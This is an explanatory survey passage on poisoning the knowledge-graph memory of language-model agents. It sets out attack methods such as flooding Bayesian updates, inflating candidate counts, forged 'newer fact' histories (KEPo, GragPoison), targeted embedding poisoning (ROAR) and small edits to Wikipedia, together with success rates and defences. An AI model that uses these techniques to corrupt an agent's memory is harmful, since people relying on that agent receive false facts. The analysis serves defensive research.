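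Singh first tested the update on LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about long conversations. On 385 questions from three conversations, he replaced Bayes' rule with last-write-wins, which keeps the newest value. A language model judge scored the answers at 72.5 with last-write-wins and 69.6 with Bayes' rule. On a stricter measure of word overlap, last-write-wins scored 36.3 and Bayes' rule 36.8. Belief updating made no useful difference, which Singh attributes to how rarely the conversations contain contradictory, unreliable statements. The extraction step also gave every statement the same reliability, so Nous could not use reliability to choose between them.

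Singh then had a language model rate each statement by its wording, with lower ratings for "maybe" and "I think" and higher ones for "confirmed" and "definitely". He tested this version on 60 invented scenarios in which speakers contradict one another or facts change.

| Type of scenario | Nous with ratings | Last-write-wins | Language model reading all statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable fact, noisy reports | 100 | 42 | 75 |
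| Conflict between confident and hedged reports | 100 | 25 | 83 |
| Clean change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Recent change | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Average of these | 100 | 67 | 90 |
| False report confident, true report hedged | 0 | 42 | 17 |

The headline result of 100 against 67 excludes the fifth type of scenario, where Nous did worst. The average over all five types is 80 against 62. Singh wrote the other four types so that confident speakers were right, and he calls the result a proof of mechanism rather than evidence about natural conversation. An attacker would choose the fifth type, in which a false claim about a database is phrased as "confirmed" and "verified". The rating model gave such statements an average reliability of 0.96.

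### How many messages reverse a belief

Suppose that only 6 and 9 bar are candidates for P7, and the agent's odds are 9 to 1 in favour of 6. An attacker sends messages that give 9 bar, and the agent treats them as independent. After m messages, the odds in favour of 6 bar are

9 × ((1 − r) / r)ᵐ

At a reliability of 0.6, each message multiplies the odds by two-thirds. Five messages reduce them to about 1.2 to 1. The sixth reduces them to 0.8 to 1, and the agent now believes 9 bar.

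| Reliability of each message | Messages needed to reverse 9-to-1 odds |
|---|---|
| 0.96 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 6 |
| 0.55 | 11 |
| 0.51 | 55 |
| 0.5 | no number is enough |

At 0.5, the message is equally likely whichever figure is true, so it carries no information and the odds stay at 9 to 1. Above 0.5, the value only determines how many messages the attacker has to send, and software can send 55 as easily as six. If the agent knew that all six messages at 0.6 were one person repeating a claim, it could count them once, and the odds would be 6 to 1 in favour of the true figure.

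Gradual forgetting makes the attack easier. If the agent's probabilities have moved halfway towards equal, the probability of 6 bar has dropped from 0.9 to 0.7, and three messages at 0.6 are enough for the attack to succeed.

### Capping trust by channel

Since attackers control their own wording, Singh limits how much the wording can count. Each channel has a trust level, lower for scraped web pages than for the user, and

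reliability = min(provenance, content)

where provenance is the trust level of the channel and content is the rating of the wording. Careful hedging can lower a report's reliability, but a confident tone cannot raise it above the channel's level.

In a simulation, Singh established a true value with four trusted reports, then sent false reports through a channel with a trust level of 0.2. Each entry in the table gives the attack success rate over 400 trials.

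| Method | 1 false report | 3 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last-write-wins | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Most frequent value | 0% | 0% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust based on wording | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Trust capped by channel | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The cap worked for channels with trust levels up to 0.5 and failed above about 0.55, which is close to what the flood calculation predicts. Singh assigned the trust levels himself, so the experiment does not show how a system would learn them. All the evidence comes from one author's preprint, and the attack tests are simulations apart from a small demonstration with a coding assistant.

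The published formula also has a weakness that this simulation doesn't show, because the simulation has only one true value and one false one. The limit of 0.5 applies only when there are two candidate values. With k candidates, a report is neutral at a reliability of 1/k and counts in favour of its claim above that. If an attacker first adds invented figures to P7's record until there are six candidates, reports with a reliability of 0.2 count in favour of their claims, and ten of them for the same value would reverse odds of 9 to 1 against it.

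The other weakness is that a report with trust below the neutral point makes the claim it reports seem less likely. With two candidates and a trust level of 0.2, each report of 6 bar divides the odds for 6 bar by four. An attacker could therefore make the agent switch to 9 bar by sending the true figure, 6 bar, twice through a distrusted channel. Both weaknesses are inferred from the formula as written, not observed in an experiment. A program could avoid them by ignoring low-trust reports.

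But then it would also ignore true reports from those channels. Singh tested a version of this problem by sending true corrections through a channel with a trust level of 0.3. Accuracy fell from 100 percent to 54 percent on average, and to 21 percent in the noisiest scenarios. If the graph has the wrong limit for P7 and the only correction is on the manufacturer's website, a cap on web sources will preserve the error.

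### Following untrusted text through the system

The cap also fails if a false claim reaches the agent through something it trusts. In Singh's simulation, the attack success rate went back up to 100 percent when the false reports passed through a trusted tool that had taken in the attacker's data. It returned to 0 when the reports kept the trust level of their original source. Preserving that trust level through every summary, tool and copy is called taint tracking. Singh calls it a requirement of the defence, but he did not implement it, and the simulation supplied the correct trust level instead.

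*Securing LLM-Agent Long-Term Memory Against Poisoning* proposes rules for passing the label on. If the agent writes a note based on an untrusted page, or a trusted tool repeats the page's claim, the note or the tool's output is as untrusted as the page. An attacker therefore can't make a claim more trusted by getting the agent to reword it.

However, distrust spreads quickly. Suppose 2 percent of a graph's statements are untrusted and a language model reads 50 random statements before writing a new one. The chance that at least one of the 50 is untrusted is 1 − 0.98⁵⁰, or about 64 percent. Without a record of which statements the model actually used, a strict tracker would have to mark most new statements as untrusted, and the cap would then give them little weight.

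### An attacker who behaves well first

A system can adjust its trust in each writer based on their behavior, instead of fixing trust levels by channel. *SuperLocalMemory* (Bhardwaj, 2026) describes a shared memory that raises an agent's trust score for consistent writes and lowers it for contradictions, flagged content and sudden bursts of activity. An agent whose score falls below 0.3 can no longer write or delete.

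Bhardwaj tested this against an attacker that behaved normally for 100 operations and then began inserting contradictory content. The attacker's score fell from 0.902 to 0.249, so the system would eventually have blocked it. Honest agents ended at about 0.95, and the system blocked none of them.

The test did not measure how many false statements got in before the attacker's score reached 0.3. Each agent performed 200 operations, so the attacker had about 100 in which to insert false content. If each false write counted equally as evidence against it, the attacker would have made about 77 before its score fell that far. Bhardwaj also gives a different scoring formula for the running system. If a writer starts its attack with a perfect score and receives only the standard penalty for contradictions, that formula allows about 84 false writes, and an attacker needs only one to get P7 overloaded.

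The score also falls only if the system detects the false writes. In this synthetic test they contradicted existing content, but a false maximum for a pump with no recorded limit would not contradict anything in the graph. And if the graph already contains a false figure, an honest writer who corrects it loses trust. Reputation can therefore limit a long campaign by one writer, provided that the false writes are detected, but it offers little protection against a single well-chosen false write.

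### Provenance in the selector

A system can also accept untrusted statements and rank them lower when it selects what the agent will read. Karunanidhi (2026), in *Utility Under Attack*, tested this in Aegis, an agent memory that he develops. Aegis stores text rather than triples, but a graph's selector could use the same scoring rule. Leaving out some smaller terms, a memory's score is

wₛ × similarity + wₜ × trust

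Similarity measures how closely the memory matches the question. Trust is 0 for untrusted channels and 0.7 for the agent's ordinary conversations with its user.

For each of 120 questions, a language model wrote three short exchanges that stated a false answer in words close to the question's. These 360 texts made up 1.2 percent of the memory, and the share of correct answers fell from 85 to 30 percent. Aegis also screens new memories for hidden instructions, but it rejected none of the 360 because they contained only wrong facts, which a filter cannot detect from the text alone.

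With Aegis's default weights, wₛ = 0.60 and wₜ = 0.15, ranking by provenance brought accuracy to only 31.7 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from no defence. The reason is simple arithmetic. An untrusted memory outranks a trusted one if its advantage in similarity is greater than

0.7 × wₜ / wₛ

The limit is 0.175 with the default weights, and the false texts had an advantage of 0.32. Karunanidhi then changed the weights to wₛ = 0.45 and wₜ = 0.35, which raised the limit to 0.544. Accuracy rose to 47.5 percent, so the finding of no benefit applies only to the default setting.

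However, the heavier weight worked by shutting out untrusted memories almost completely. Karunanidhi demonstrated this with two further sets of memories:

| What the untrusted memories contained | Accuracy without the ranking | Accuracy with the heavier weight |
|---|---|---|
| Many harmless texts and the false answers | 31.7% | 70.0% |
| The true evidence, with no attack | 85.8% | 4.2% |

In the second case, the agent received none of the true evidence for any of the 120 questions. It usually declined to answer instead of inventing something, but that is enough for an attacker who wants to hide a fact. The 70 percent is also inflated, because none of the harmless texts held an answer and removing them made the search easier.

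Karunanidhi suggests reserving a limited share of the selected statements for untrusted sources instead of lowering their scores. With such a quota, the agent could see both the trusted 6 bar and the untrusted 9 bar, but he has not built or tested it. His attacker did not try to adapt to the ranking, so one that did would probably do better. Trust labels also would not stop an attack in which every selected record is authentic.

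### Two worlds with the same evidence

The two factories described earlier had identical graphs but could still differ in evidence outside the graph. Suppose everything the agent receives is also identical, including every report, channel label, timestamp and record of past behaviour. In one factory, P7's maximum is still 6 bar, but an attacker has taken over the technician's account and forged a work order for a stronger casing. In the other, the fitters installed the stronger casing, and the maximum is now 9 bar.

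Every update rule then produces the same graph in both factories, so any figure it stores is wrong in one of them. Choosing at random does not help. If the rule picks 9 bar with probability q, it is wrong with probability q in the first factory and 1 − q in the second. These probabilities add up to 1, so the rule is wrong at least half the time in at least one factory.

Bayes' rule also gets one factory wrong, and its prior odds determine which one. If real casing replacements are far more common than forged work orders, believing the work order will usually be right. But an attacker can choose when to forge one, and will do so for the pump where the error does the most damage.

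Singh's cap and Karunanidhi's heavier weight had milder versions of this problem because each blocked true statements along with false ones. Changing the cap or the weight means either blocking more true statements or accepting more false ones, unless the system has some information that distinguishes them.

A trusted channel can supply that information if attackers cannot write to it. If only the fitters can sign a work order, only the second factory will have a signed order, and a rule that requires one can give the right answer in both factories. If the attacker can obtain the fitters' signing key, the evidence in the two factories is identical again, so someone has to inspect the pump.

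## False documents in automatically built graphs

An attacker without the fitters' signing key can still publish a document. Many graphs take in documents automatically, with one program collecting reports or web pages and another turning them into triples. This attacker has less control than someone who can talk to the agent directly or change its database, but experiments since 2021 have shown that published text alone can make a graph's answers wrong. Different attacks exploit different steps of the update pipeline.

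### False threat reports that experts accepted

Security teams need to learn of attacks quickly, so they were early users of automatically built graphs. *Preventing Poisoning Attacks on AI based Threat Intelligence Systems* (2018) describes CyberTwitter, a framework that turned tweets about software vulnerabilities into RDF triples and sent alerts to its users. Anyone who could post a tweet could supply input for such a graph.

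In *Generating Fake Cyber Threat Intelligence Using Transformer-Based Models* (2021), Ranade, Piplai and colleagues tested whether a language model could write false reports for systems like this. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a language model from 2019, on security blogs, vulnerability databases and reports on hacking groups, according to the survey *NLP-Based Techniques for Cyber Threat Intelligence* (2023). They then used the model's fake reports to poison a system that extracts knowledge from text. An attacker who copies this approach needs real reports to imitate and somewhere to publish the fakes, such as a forum where security researchers share findings.

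Expert review can miss false reports. Ranade and colleagues asked threat hunters, who search networks for signs of intruders, and other security professionals at US defence contractors to judge the reports. The threat hunters were as likely to accept the fake reports as the real ones. If a false report passes review, even a faithful extractor will turn it into a false triple.

The experiment is now mainly of historical interest because GPT-2 is far weaker than the models of 2026, which can presumably write more convincing fakes. It also concerned extraction, so it doesn't show how long a false triple would last in a graph that later receives true reports about the same malware.

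### How a false triple affects statements nobody edited

Graphs often lack triples they should contain, so an exact lookup may return nothing. One remedy is a learned graph embedding, which gives each entity a position in a high-dimensional space. Training adjusts these positions to fit the graph's triples. To answer a question, the system starts from the positions of the entities mentioned in the question, applies a learned transformation for each relation, and returns whatever is nearest to the result. It can therefore answer a question even if no triple states the answer.

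The drawback is that a false triple can change answers about other things. A one-dimensional toy example shows how, with the factory's low-pressure equipment at 0 and its high-pressure equipment at 10. Training places each pump to minimize the sum of its squared distances to everything it is linked to. P7 has one true link, to the low-pressure equipment. P8 is linked only to P7, because they are the same model. Both pumps end up at 0.

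Now an attacker adds two false triples that link P7 to high-pressure equipment. Training minimises

x₇² + 2(x₇ − 10)² + (x₇ − x₈)²

where x₇ and x₈ are the positions of the two pumps. Both move to 6.7, which is closer to 10 than to 0. The system now predicts that P8 belongs with the high-pressure equipment, although nobody edited P8's record. If P8 had its own true link to the low-pressure equipment, it would move only to 2.9 and the prediction would stay correct. Things with few triples of their own are therefore the easiest to mislead.

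Real embeddings are more complicated, but researchers have exploited the same effect. *LoSA* (Pokharel, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) describes earlier attacks that changed an embedding's prediction for one triple by adding or removing triples not directly connected to it. The effect is also hard to reverse because an embedding, unlike a truth maintenance system, doesn't record which premises support each conclusion. If an engineer deletes the two false triples, P8 stays at 6.7 until someone retrains the embedding.

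### ROAR: wrong answers to selected questions

Xi, Du and colleagues (2023), in *On the Security Risks of Knowledge Graph Reasoning*, built an attack called ROAR that exploits this weakness. In one of their examples, an analyst asks how to deal with malware that floods networks with traffic and targets BusyBox, a software package common on small devices. The system identifies the malware as Mirai and recommends resetting the device's credentials. An attacker might want the system to give that advice for all malware that targets BusyBox, including Brickerbot, against which resetting credentials is ineffective.

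ROAR assumes the attacker knows the general type of embedding and part of the graph, perhaps because the graph draws on public sources. The attacker does not know the trained models, their training questions or the questions users will ask. The attacker therefore trains a substitute system and chooses false triples that mislead it, hoping they will mislead the real one too. An earlier version of the study, *Towards Robust Reasoning over Knowledge Graphs* (2021), limited the attacker to 100 false triples in its cybersecurity test.

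In the medical test, the attack made the system suggest the attacker's chosen treatment for more than 97 percent of the targeted questions, with no effect on other questions. Medical graphs usually rely on curated sources, but Xi and colleagues note that as the graphs grow, they increasingly need outside data. ROAR added its false facts as ready-made triples while the graph was being built. A real attacker would first have to get the extraction step to produce those triples, and the study did not test a graph that changes while people use it.

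ROAR can also mislead a system without adding anything false to its graph, by influencing the question an analyst asks. In another example from the paper, Brickerbot's developer adds network flooding to what the malware normally does. An analyst who sees the flooding and includes it in the question may get the remedy for Mirai instead, even if every triple in the graph is true.

Xi and colleagues explored two defences: filtering out suspicious facts, and training the system on questions with misleading evidence added. They found a trade-off between resisting the attack and answering ordinary questions well. Agents built on language models usually read stored facts as text instead of comparing positions in an embedding, so ROAR's success rate doesn't apply to them.

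### Why older attacks work less well on GraphRAG

Many language-model systems use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a program finds passages relevant to a question and gives them to the model. GraphRAG first turns the documents into a graph. A language model extracts entities and relations from each passage, software groups closely linked entities into communities, and the model writes a summary of each community. A local search collects the most relevant entities and relations for questions about particular things, while a global search uses the community summaries for broad questions.

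*GraphRAG under Fire* (Liang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tests how well this design withstands false text. The attacker knows which questions to target and can add text to the collection, but cannot see the original documents, the graph or the models. The researchers used about 300 questions from each of four sources. They first tried PoisonedRAG, an older attack that adds passages stating a wrong answer to each question, and then GragPoison, which they designed for graphs. The table gives the share of questions the system answered wrongly.

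| Questions | PoisonedRAG on ordinary RAG | PoisonedRAG on GraphRAG | GragPoison on GraphRAG |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MuSiQue) | 88.4% | 57.6% | 89.2% |
| Geography | 71.6% | 59.3% | 76.1% |
| Medicine | 69.5% | 58.9% | 75.8% |
| Cybersecurity | 97.4% | 68.4% | 96.4% |

Liang and colleagues give two reasons why PoisonedRAG did worse against the graph. During extraction, the language model sometimes left out the false claim, or kept the true version when it saw both in the same passage. The selector also favoured entities with many connections, and a newly invented answer usually had few.

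The second safeguard is weak because the number of connections shows only how much someone has written about a thing, and an attacker can write more. If a false maximum pressure of 9 bar for P7 comes with invented statements about the seals and valves that pressure requires, it may look better established than the true maximum of 6 bar, which appears once in a datasheet.

### One false relation, several wrong answers

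GragPoison exploits relations that many questions depend on. Whether P7 may run at 8 bar and which relief valve it needs both depend on its maximum pressure, so one false maximum can make both answers wrong. Liang and colleagues used a language model to infer, from the targeted questions alone, which relations those questions probably shared. Each false relation affected 2.3 to 3.4 questions on average when GPT-4o wrote the false text. GragPoison needed 16 to 32 percent less text per question than PoisonedRAG.

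The attack adds supporting statements to make the false relation well connected, and presents the falsehood as a later development that replaces the true fact. Adding supporting statements raised the attack's success rate by 40 to 60 percentage points, and removing the claim to be more recent lowered it by 18 points on average. The steps that fail are therefore selection, where the selector treats connections as a sign of importance, and merging, where the language model treats the newer statement as the current one.

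These results could include questions that GraphRAG would have answered wrongly without any attack. Such questions are unlikely to explain most of the results, because the attack also succeeded on 74 to 95 percent of questions when it had to produce one particular wrong answer. The paper's highest success rate, about 98 percent, comes from tests in which the attacker knew which part of the graph each question would use. Without that knowledge, the highest rate was 96.9 percent.

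The attack had no measurable effect on the other questions the researchers sampled, so someone who monitors GraphRAG's average accuracy might not notice anything wrong. Liang and colleagues tried five defences:

| Defence | Result |
|---|---|
| Rephrase the question | Success fell by 0 to 2.9 points |
| Let the model use its own knowledge too | Success fell by 0.9 to 5.8 points |
| Generate three answers and compare their reasoning | Stopped roughly 10% of attacks in geography and medicine, but did not work in cybersecurity |
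| Flag text that a language model finds surprising | Little better than chance against text by GPT-4o |
| Label each passage with a trust score | Success fell from 89.2% to 45.7% on general knowledge |

Rephrasing doesn't help because the new wording still refers to the same entities, so the selector finds the same false relation. The fourth defence relies on perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text. It did somewhat better against text generated by the smaller model Llama 3.1-8B, but when it caught 80 percent of the false passages, it also flagged 60 percent of the genuine ones.

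Trust scores were the only defence with a large effect. The researchers gave questionable sources 3 out of 5 and clean ones 5 out of 5, so the system had the right labels from the start, as in Singh's simulation. Even with correct labels, the attack succeeded almost half the time.

### Small edits to trusted documents

Trust scores are less useful if the attacker can edit a trusted source, because a system that trusts the source would also trust the altered text. *A Few Words Can Distort Graphs* (Wen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) examines an attacker who changes a few words in existing documents, such as a Wikipedia article, rather than adding new ones.

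The first of the two attacks targets chosen questions. The attacker looks for a part of the graph where a small change would have a large effect, then uses a language model to slightly change the facts or tone of the corresponding passages. Extraction works as intended on the false text, so the falsehood ends up in both the triples and the community summaries.

| Document | Targeted questions answered as the attacker wanted | Average number of words changed |
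|---|---|---|
| *The Little Prince* | 93.1% | 155 |
| Wikipedia on the 2007–2008 financial crisis | 89.5% | 325 |
| Wikipedia on Japan's asset price bubble | 91.2% | 334 |

The researchers emphasise their smallest successful edit, 48 words in *The Little Prince*, or about 0.05 percent of the text by their count. Average edits were larger, from 0.16 percent for *The Little Prince* to 0.81 percent for the financial crisis article. The researchers wrote only 20 to 30 questions per document, so one question can change a success rate by 3 to 5 percentage points.

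The attacker may also need to know more than the paper suggests. Wen and colleagues assume that the attacker has no access to the graph, but their method begins by comparing the graph's communities and measuring how central an entity is in each. An attacker might be able to do this on a copy built from the same public documents, but that would not work if the system also used private documents or if its graph differed much from the copy.

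The second attack tries to make answers less accurate in general, and the attacker doesn't need to see the graph. It targets entity resolution, in which GraphRAG must link different mentions of the same entity, such as a person's name and a later "he" or "the president". The attacker makes some of these references vaguer while keeping each sentence fluent and close to its original meaning. The graph then contains several nodes for one person, each with only some of the facts, and GraphRAG answers incorrectly when a question needs facts from two of them.

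This attack changed only 60 words in Wikipedia's article on the Russo-Ukrainian War and 32 in *The Little Prince*, reportedly under 0.05 percent of each text. It reduced GraphRAG's accuracy on the test questions from 95 to 50 percent, and that of LightRAG, a simpler system of the same kind, from 90 to 45 percent. Replacing words with synonyms, without targeting these references, reduced accuracy only to 85 percent on both systems.

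The graph from the altered war article had almost as many nodes as the original (327 versus 347) but kept only 28 percent of the original relations. The attack may not explain all of that difference, since a language model can extract different relations from the same text on different runs. Wen and colleagues give no figures for a second graph built from the unedited article.

This attack can do great damage without adding any false triples. Every statement about each node may still be true, as when one pump is split into separate nodes for "feed pump 7" and P7, and a consistency check finds no errors.

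Wen and colleagues tested a perplexity filter and a language model that looked for tampering. Against the targeted attack, the language model found 12 percent of the altered passages, and only 14 percent of its alarms were correct. The filter did worse. For the second attack, they also compared the meaning of each passage before and after the edit, which caught 6 percent of the changes. That is unsurprising, because the edits were meant to preserve meaning.

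A word-by-word comparison with an earlier version would reveal every change, and someone could review them all on a page that rarely changes. But a reviewer could easily miss 60 altered words among hundreds of legitimate edits to an article about a current war. The researchers altered the text directly and rebuilt the graph from it, so they did not test whether Wikipedia's volunteers would catch such edits.

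### A falsehood presented as the latest development

GragPoison presented false information as more recent as one part of its attack. *KEPo* (Knowledge Evolution Poison), by Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), makes this the central idea. The attacker can ask the system questions and publish text where the system may find it, but cannot see the documents or the graph. The attacker first asks the targeted question and gets the true answer. A language model then writes a short history in which the true fact was once correct, an event changed it, and the false claim is now correct.

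For pump P7, such a history would give the maximum as 6 bar until a new casing raised it to 9. This is the false update described earlier, which no one can disprove from the datasheet and old inspection reports.

A system that prefers newer facts will then choose 9 bar. Recording dates more carefully doesn't solve the problem, because the forged history is newer than the datasheet by both its publication date and the date of the supposed event.

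The invented history also makes the claim look less suspicious to a language model. Chen and colleagues measure this with conditional perplexity, which is high when a new text Y is surprising given what the system already knows, X:

C-PPL(Y | X) = p(Y | X)^(−1/|Y|)

Here p is the probability that a language model assigns to Y after reading X, and |Y| is the length of Y in tokens, the word fragments that a model processes. Suppose a bare claim of 9 bar is 10 tokens long and has a probability of 10⁻²⁰ given the datasheet. Its perplexity is 10^(20/10), or 100. A longer version adds 10 tokens about a new casing. If those tokens have a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ and make the 9 bar claim almost certain, the perplexity of all 20 tokens is 10^(15/20), or about 5.6.

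Much of the drop comes from the extra length. Even if the event were as improbable as the bare claim, the perplexity would be 10 instead of 100, because the same improbability is spread over twice as many tokens. A low perplexity therefore doesn't show that a story is likely to be true.

Chen and colleagues tested KEPo and the two earlier attacks on several systems. The figures are attack success rates averaged over three sets of questions. An attack succeeds when the answer supports the attacker's chosen claim.

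| System | PoisonedRAG | GragPoison | KEPo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RAG | 79.8% | 79.5% | 79.8% |
| GraphRAG, local search | 40.1% | 53.8% | 72.2% |
| GraphRAG, global search | 10.7% | 10.7% | 31.7% |
| LightRAG, local search | 33.1% | 49.1% | 65.3% |
| LightRAG, global search | 27.2% | 36.9% | 50.3% |
| HippoRAG 2 | 45.6% | 46.9% | 61.7% |

KEPo was the most successful of the three attacks on every graph system, but all the graphs gave some protection compared with ordinary RAG. Global search gave the most protection because a few false passages have little influence on the summary of a large community. But it can't replace local search for a question about P7, because the answer depends on a detail that a summary may leave out.

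Some of KEPo's successes may be on questions that GraphRAG already answered wrongly. Among questions that GraphRAG answered correctly before the attack, KEPo succeeded on 63.1 percent with local search and 27.1 percent with global search.

Success rates also depend heavily on the questions. With local search, GragPoison succeeded on 80.2 percent of MuSiQue questions, fairly close to the 89.2 percent that Liang and colleagues reported. It succeeded on only 28.7 percent of medical questions, while Liang and colleagues reported 75.8 percent on a different set of medical questions. These percentages do not give the chance that an attack on another graph would succeed.

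Chen and colleagues tested how much the invented history contributed by removing parts of it and repeating the attack on LightRAG with questions about stories. The full attack had succeeded on 63.3 percent of these questions with local search. The success rate fell to 46.5 percent without the account of how the true fact gave way to the false one, and to 36.6 percent when they also removed the invented background to the true fact.

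Chen and colleagues tested three defences on GraphRAG's global search: rephrasing questions, telling the model to ignore instructions in retrieved text, and filtering out passages with suspicious commands. None lowered the attack's success rate by even one percentage point. The last two target instructions, so they don't address a forged history that contains only claims. The team did not test trust scores or a requirement for independent evidence of the supposed event.

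### Rebuilding a graph and updating it online

The GraphRAG experiments do not show how well these attacks work against an agent that updates its graph as it works. Liang and colleagues rebuilt the graph from scratch for each size of document collection, because GraphRAG must reprocess everything when its documents change. The attack succeeded on 92.5 percent of questions with a quarter of the documents and 89.2 percent with all of them. They interpret this as evidence that the attack is resilient to updates, but they did not add false text to a graph already in use. Wen and colleagues also rebuilt their graphs, and Chen and colleagues describe a graph constructed from a poisoned collection.

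Once someone has identified a false document, the operator can revoke it simply by deleting it and rebuilding the graph, which also removes every triple and summary derived from it. An agent that adds facts one at a time has to use its provenance records to find those triples and summaries.

The two approaches also differ in how likely they are to pick up a short-lived falsehood. Suppose someone falsifies the page about P7 and an editor restores it an hour later. A system that reads the page once a week, at a time the attacker can't predict, has a 1 in 168 chance of reading the false version. If it does, the error lasts until the next rebuild. An agent that checks the page every ten minutes will almost certainly read the false version, but it will also see the correction soon afterwards. If it skips the restored page because it has already processed the same text, the graph keeps 9 bar instead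 of going back to 6 bar.

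## Graphiti: retiring facts that are outdated or false

An agent that adds facts to a graph one at a time also has to retire them that way. Graphiti, an open-source program from the company Zep, retires a fact by adding dates to it instead of deleting it. *Zep* (Rasmussen, Paliychuk and colleagues, 2025) presents the company's memory service for language-model agents, which runs on Graphiti.

### Two timelines for every fact

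Graphiti stores each message or document it receives as an "episode". A language model extracts entities and facts from the episode, and Graphiti places each fact on an edge between two entities. According to Zep's *Graph overview*, each fact keeps links to its source episodes. *ElephantBroker* (2026) notes that Graphiti also writes summaries of clusters in the graph.

Every fact can have four dates, which Zep's *Facts* defines like this:

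| Field | Meaning |
|---|---|
| valid_at | When the fact began to hold in the world |
| invalid_at | When it stopped holding in the world |
| created_at | When the system added the fact |
| expired_at | When the system marked the fact as invalidated |

The system infers the first two from the text and from a reference date supplied with the episode. If an episode dated 15 May reads "Bob works at Acme", the fact's starting date is 15 May. If it reads "Bob started working at Acme one week ago", the starting date is 8 May. In the first case, Bob may have worked at Acme for years, so valid_at can be the date a fact was reported rather than the date it became true.

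Suppose the agent read P7's datasheet on 5 January. The fitters gave the pump a stronger casing on 12 March, and the agent read their work order on 20 March. The graph then holds two facts about the maximum pressure:

| Maximum | valid_at | invalid_at | created_at | expired_at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 bar | 5 January | 12 March | 5 January | 20 March |
| 9 bar | 12 March | none | 20 March | none |

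These entries follow the pattern in Graphiti's *Temporal model*, where one chief executive succeeds another and the system records the change more than a year later. With both timelines, an engineer can look up both what P7's limit was on 15 March (9 bar) and what limit the agent would have given that day (6 bar). Someone investigating a decision made on 15 March may need both answers.

### A false report produces the same entries

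Suppose nobody touched P7 and the work order is a forgery with the same wording and dates. The language model can extract the same facts from it, and Graphiti then fills in the same dates, so the true figure of 6 bar gets an end date and the false figure of 9 bar becomes current. Only the link to the source episode could reveal a difference, and it won't if the attacker sent the forgery from the fitters' own account. Zep warns in its documentation that the validity fields do not establish that a fact or its source is true.

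Keeping the old fact makes the damage easier to repair. The 6 bar entry is still in the graph with its link to the datasheet, and the 9 bar entry's created_at and expired_at dates show when the agent could have used the false figure.

The repair can introduce a new error, though. If the forgery is discovered on 2 April and the agent treats the discovery as an ordinary change, it will give the 9 bar fact an end date of 2 April. The graph's history will then show that P7 could take 9 bar from 12 March to 2 April, which was never true. The four fields have no separate value for a fact that was false from the start. An operator could set invalid_at equal to valid_at, so that the fact held for no time, but someone has to recognise that this is a correction and not another refit.

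### What each way of handling the old value costs

A system that learns of a new maximum for P7 has four main options:

| Policy | After a real refit | After a false report | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overwrite 6 with 9 | Only the true figure remains | Only the false figure remains | The history is gone |
| Append 9 beside 6 | Both figures look current | Both figures look current | The agent has to guess |
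| Expire 6 and add 9 | 9 is current and 6 is history | 9 is current, but 6 is recoverable | The system must notice the conflict, and every search must respect the dates |
| Keep both with dates and sources, and let the reader decide | The reader can work out that 9 is current | The reader may notice the weak source | Someone has to resolve the conflict for every question |

*Personalized State-Transition-Aware Memory for Clinical Agents* (Haghifam, Rajabi and colleagues, 2026) describes the first two drawbacks in medicine. If a doctor raises a patient's insulin dose, a system that only appends may return both doses when someone asks for the current one. Overwriting the old dose removes evidence that a doctor may need to understand the patient's treatment. The paper also mentions APEX-MEM, which takes the last option, storing everything and resolving changes when a question arrives.

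Expiring the old fact looks like the best compromise for P7, but it works only if the system recognises that the new fact replaces it and the selector leaves out the expired fact when a question is about the present.

### Replacing a value by rule

*Temporal Validity in Retrieval Memory* (Yadav, 2026) shows that measuring the similarity of two statements is a poor way to tell whether one replaces the other. "The maximum is 6 bar" and "the maximum is 9 bar" contradict each other but differ by only one word, whereas two statements of the same fact may share few words. In a set of 98 labelled pairs, the average similarity was 0.81 for contradictions and 0.80 for duplicates.

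Yadav's system, MemStrata, uses a fixed rule instead of a language model to decide whether two triples conflict. If a new triple has the same subject and relation as a stored one but a different value, MemStrata closes the old triple's validity interval and opens one for the new triple. It keeps the old triple, but ordinary searches cannot return it.

Yadav tested the rule on four sets of 20 to 30 software changes, such as new function names and configuration values. MemStrata answered 95 to 100 percent of questions correctly, while ordinary retrieval, which kept both versions, answered 20 to 47 percent correctly. When the model had to give an answer, it gave the outdated value in 15 to 40 percent of cases with ordinary retrieval and in at most 3 percent with MemStrata. When Yadav switched the rule off and kept everything, average accuracy fell from 99 to 33 percent, so the rule accounts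 for nearly all of the gain.

These tests suit the rule very well because each fact followed a template and had one value, and only the order of arrival indicated which statement was current. Yadav, who develops MemStrata commercially, acknowledges that extraction would be the main difficulty with ordinary prose. The rule cannot match "P7" with "feed pump 7" unless entity resolution has already linked them. As Yadav describes it, the rule also favours whichever statement arrives last, so an old datasheet that the agent reads late could replace a newer figure.

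For the same reason, the rule does not protect against a false report. The tests covered only honest changes, where the newest statement was always right.

### Graphiti's low scores in a test of forgetting

*Control-Plane Placement Shapes Forgetting* (Yang, 2026) tested Graphiti and other memory systems on 385 cases designed to be difficult. Each case loads some facts, changes or removes one, and then asks a question. A program checks the ten highest-ranked results, and the system passes if they contain every required string and no forbidden one.

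A case about P7 might require "9 bar" and forbid "6 bar". A system that returned "P7 can take nine bar" would fail because the required string is missing, even though the answer is right. A system that returned the 6 bar fact alongside the 9 bar one would also fail, even if it gave the date the old limit ended.

The table compares Graphiti with Mem0, another memory system, which Yang tested in two configurations.

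| Type of change | Graphiti | Mem0 storing the original text | Mem0 with a language model managing entries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replacements with dates | 24% (9 of 37) | 100% | 8% |
| Replacements in different words | 13% (5 of 38) | 82% | 0% |
| Several replacements in a row | 5% (2 of 39) | 92% | 10% |
| Replacing one half of a two-part sentence | 3% (1 of 40) | 0% | 8% |

Graphiti passed 17 of the 242 cases it could attempt. Another 143 cases required operations it lacks, such as deleting everything that matches a query. Yang calls the result a categorical mismatch with the benchmark, because Graphiti writes its own sentence for each fact and discards the original wording, which the test checks for.

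This explains some failures better than others. Losing a required string makes a system fail, but losing a forbidden string helps it pass. A system can also fail by returning an old fact. Yang attributes Mem0's decline to this, because the language model managing its entries tended to link the new fact to the old one and keep both.

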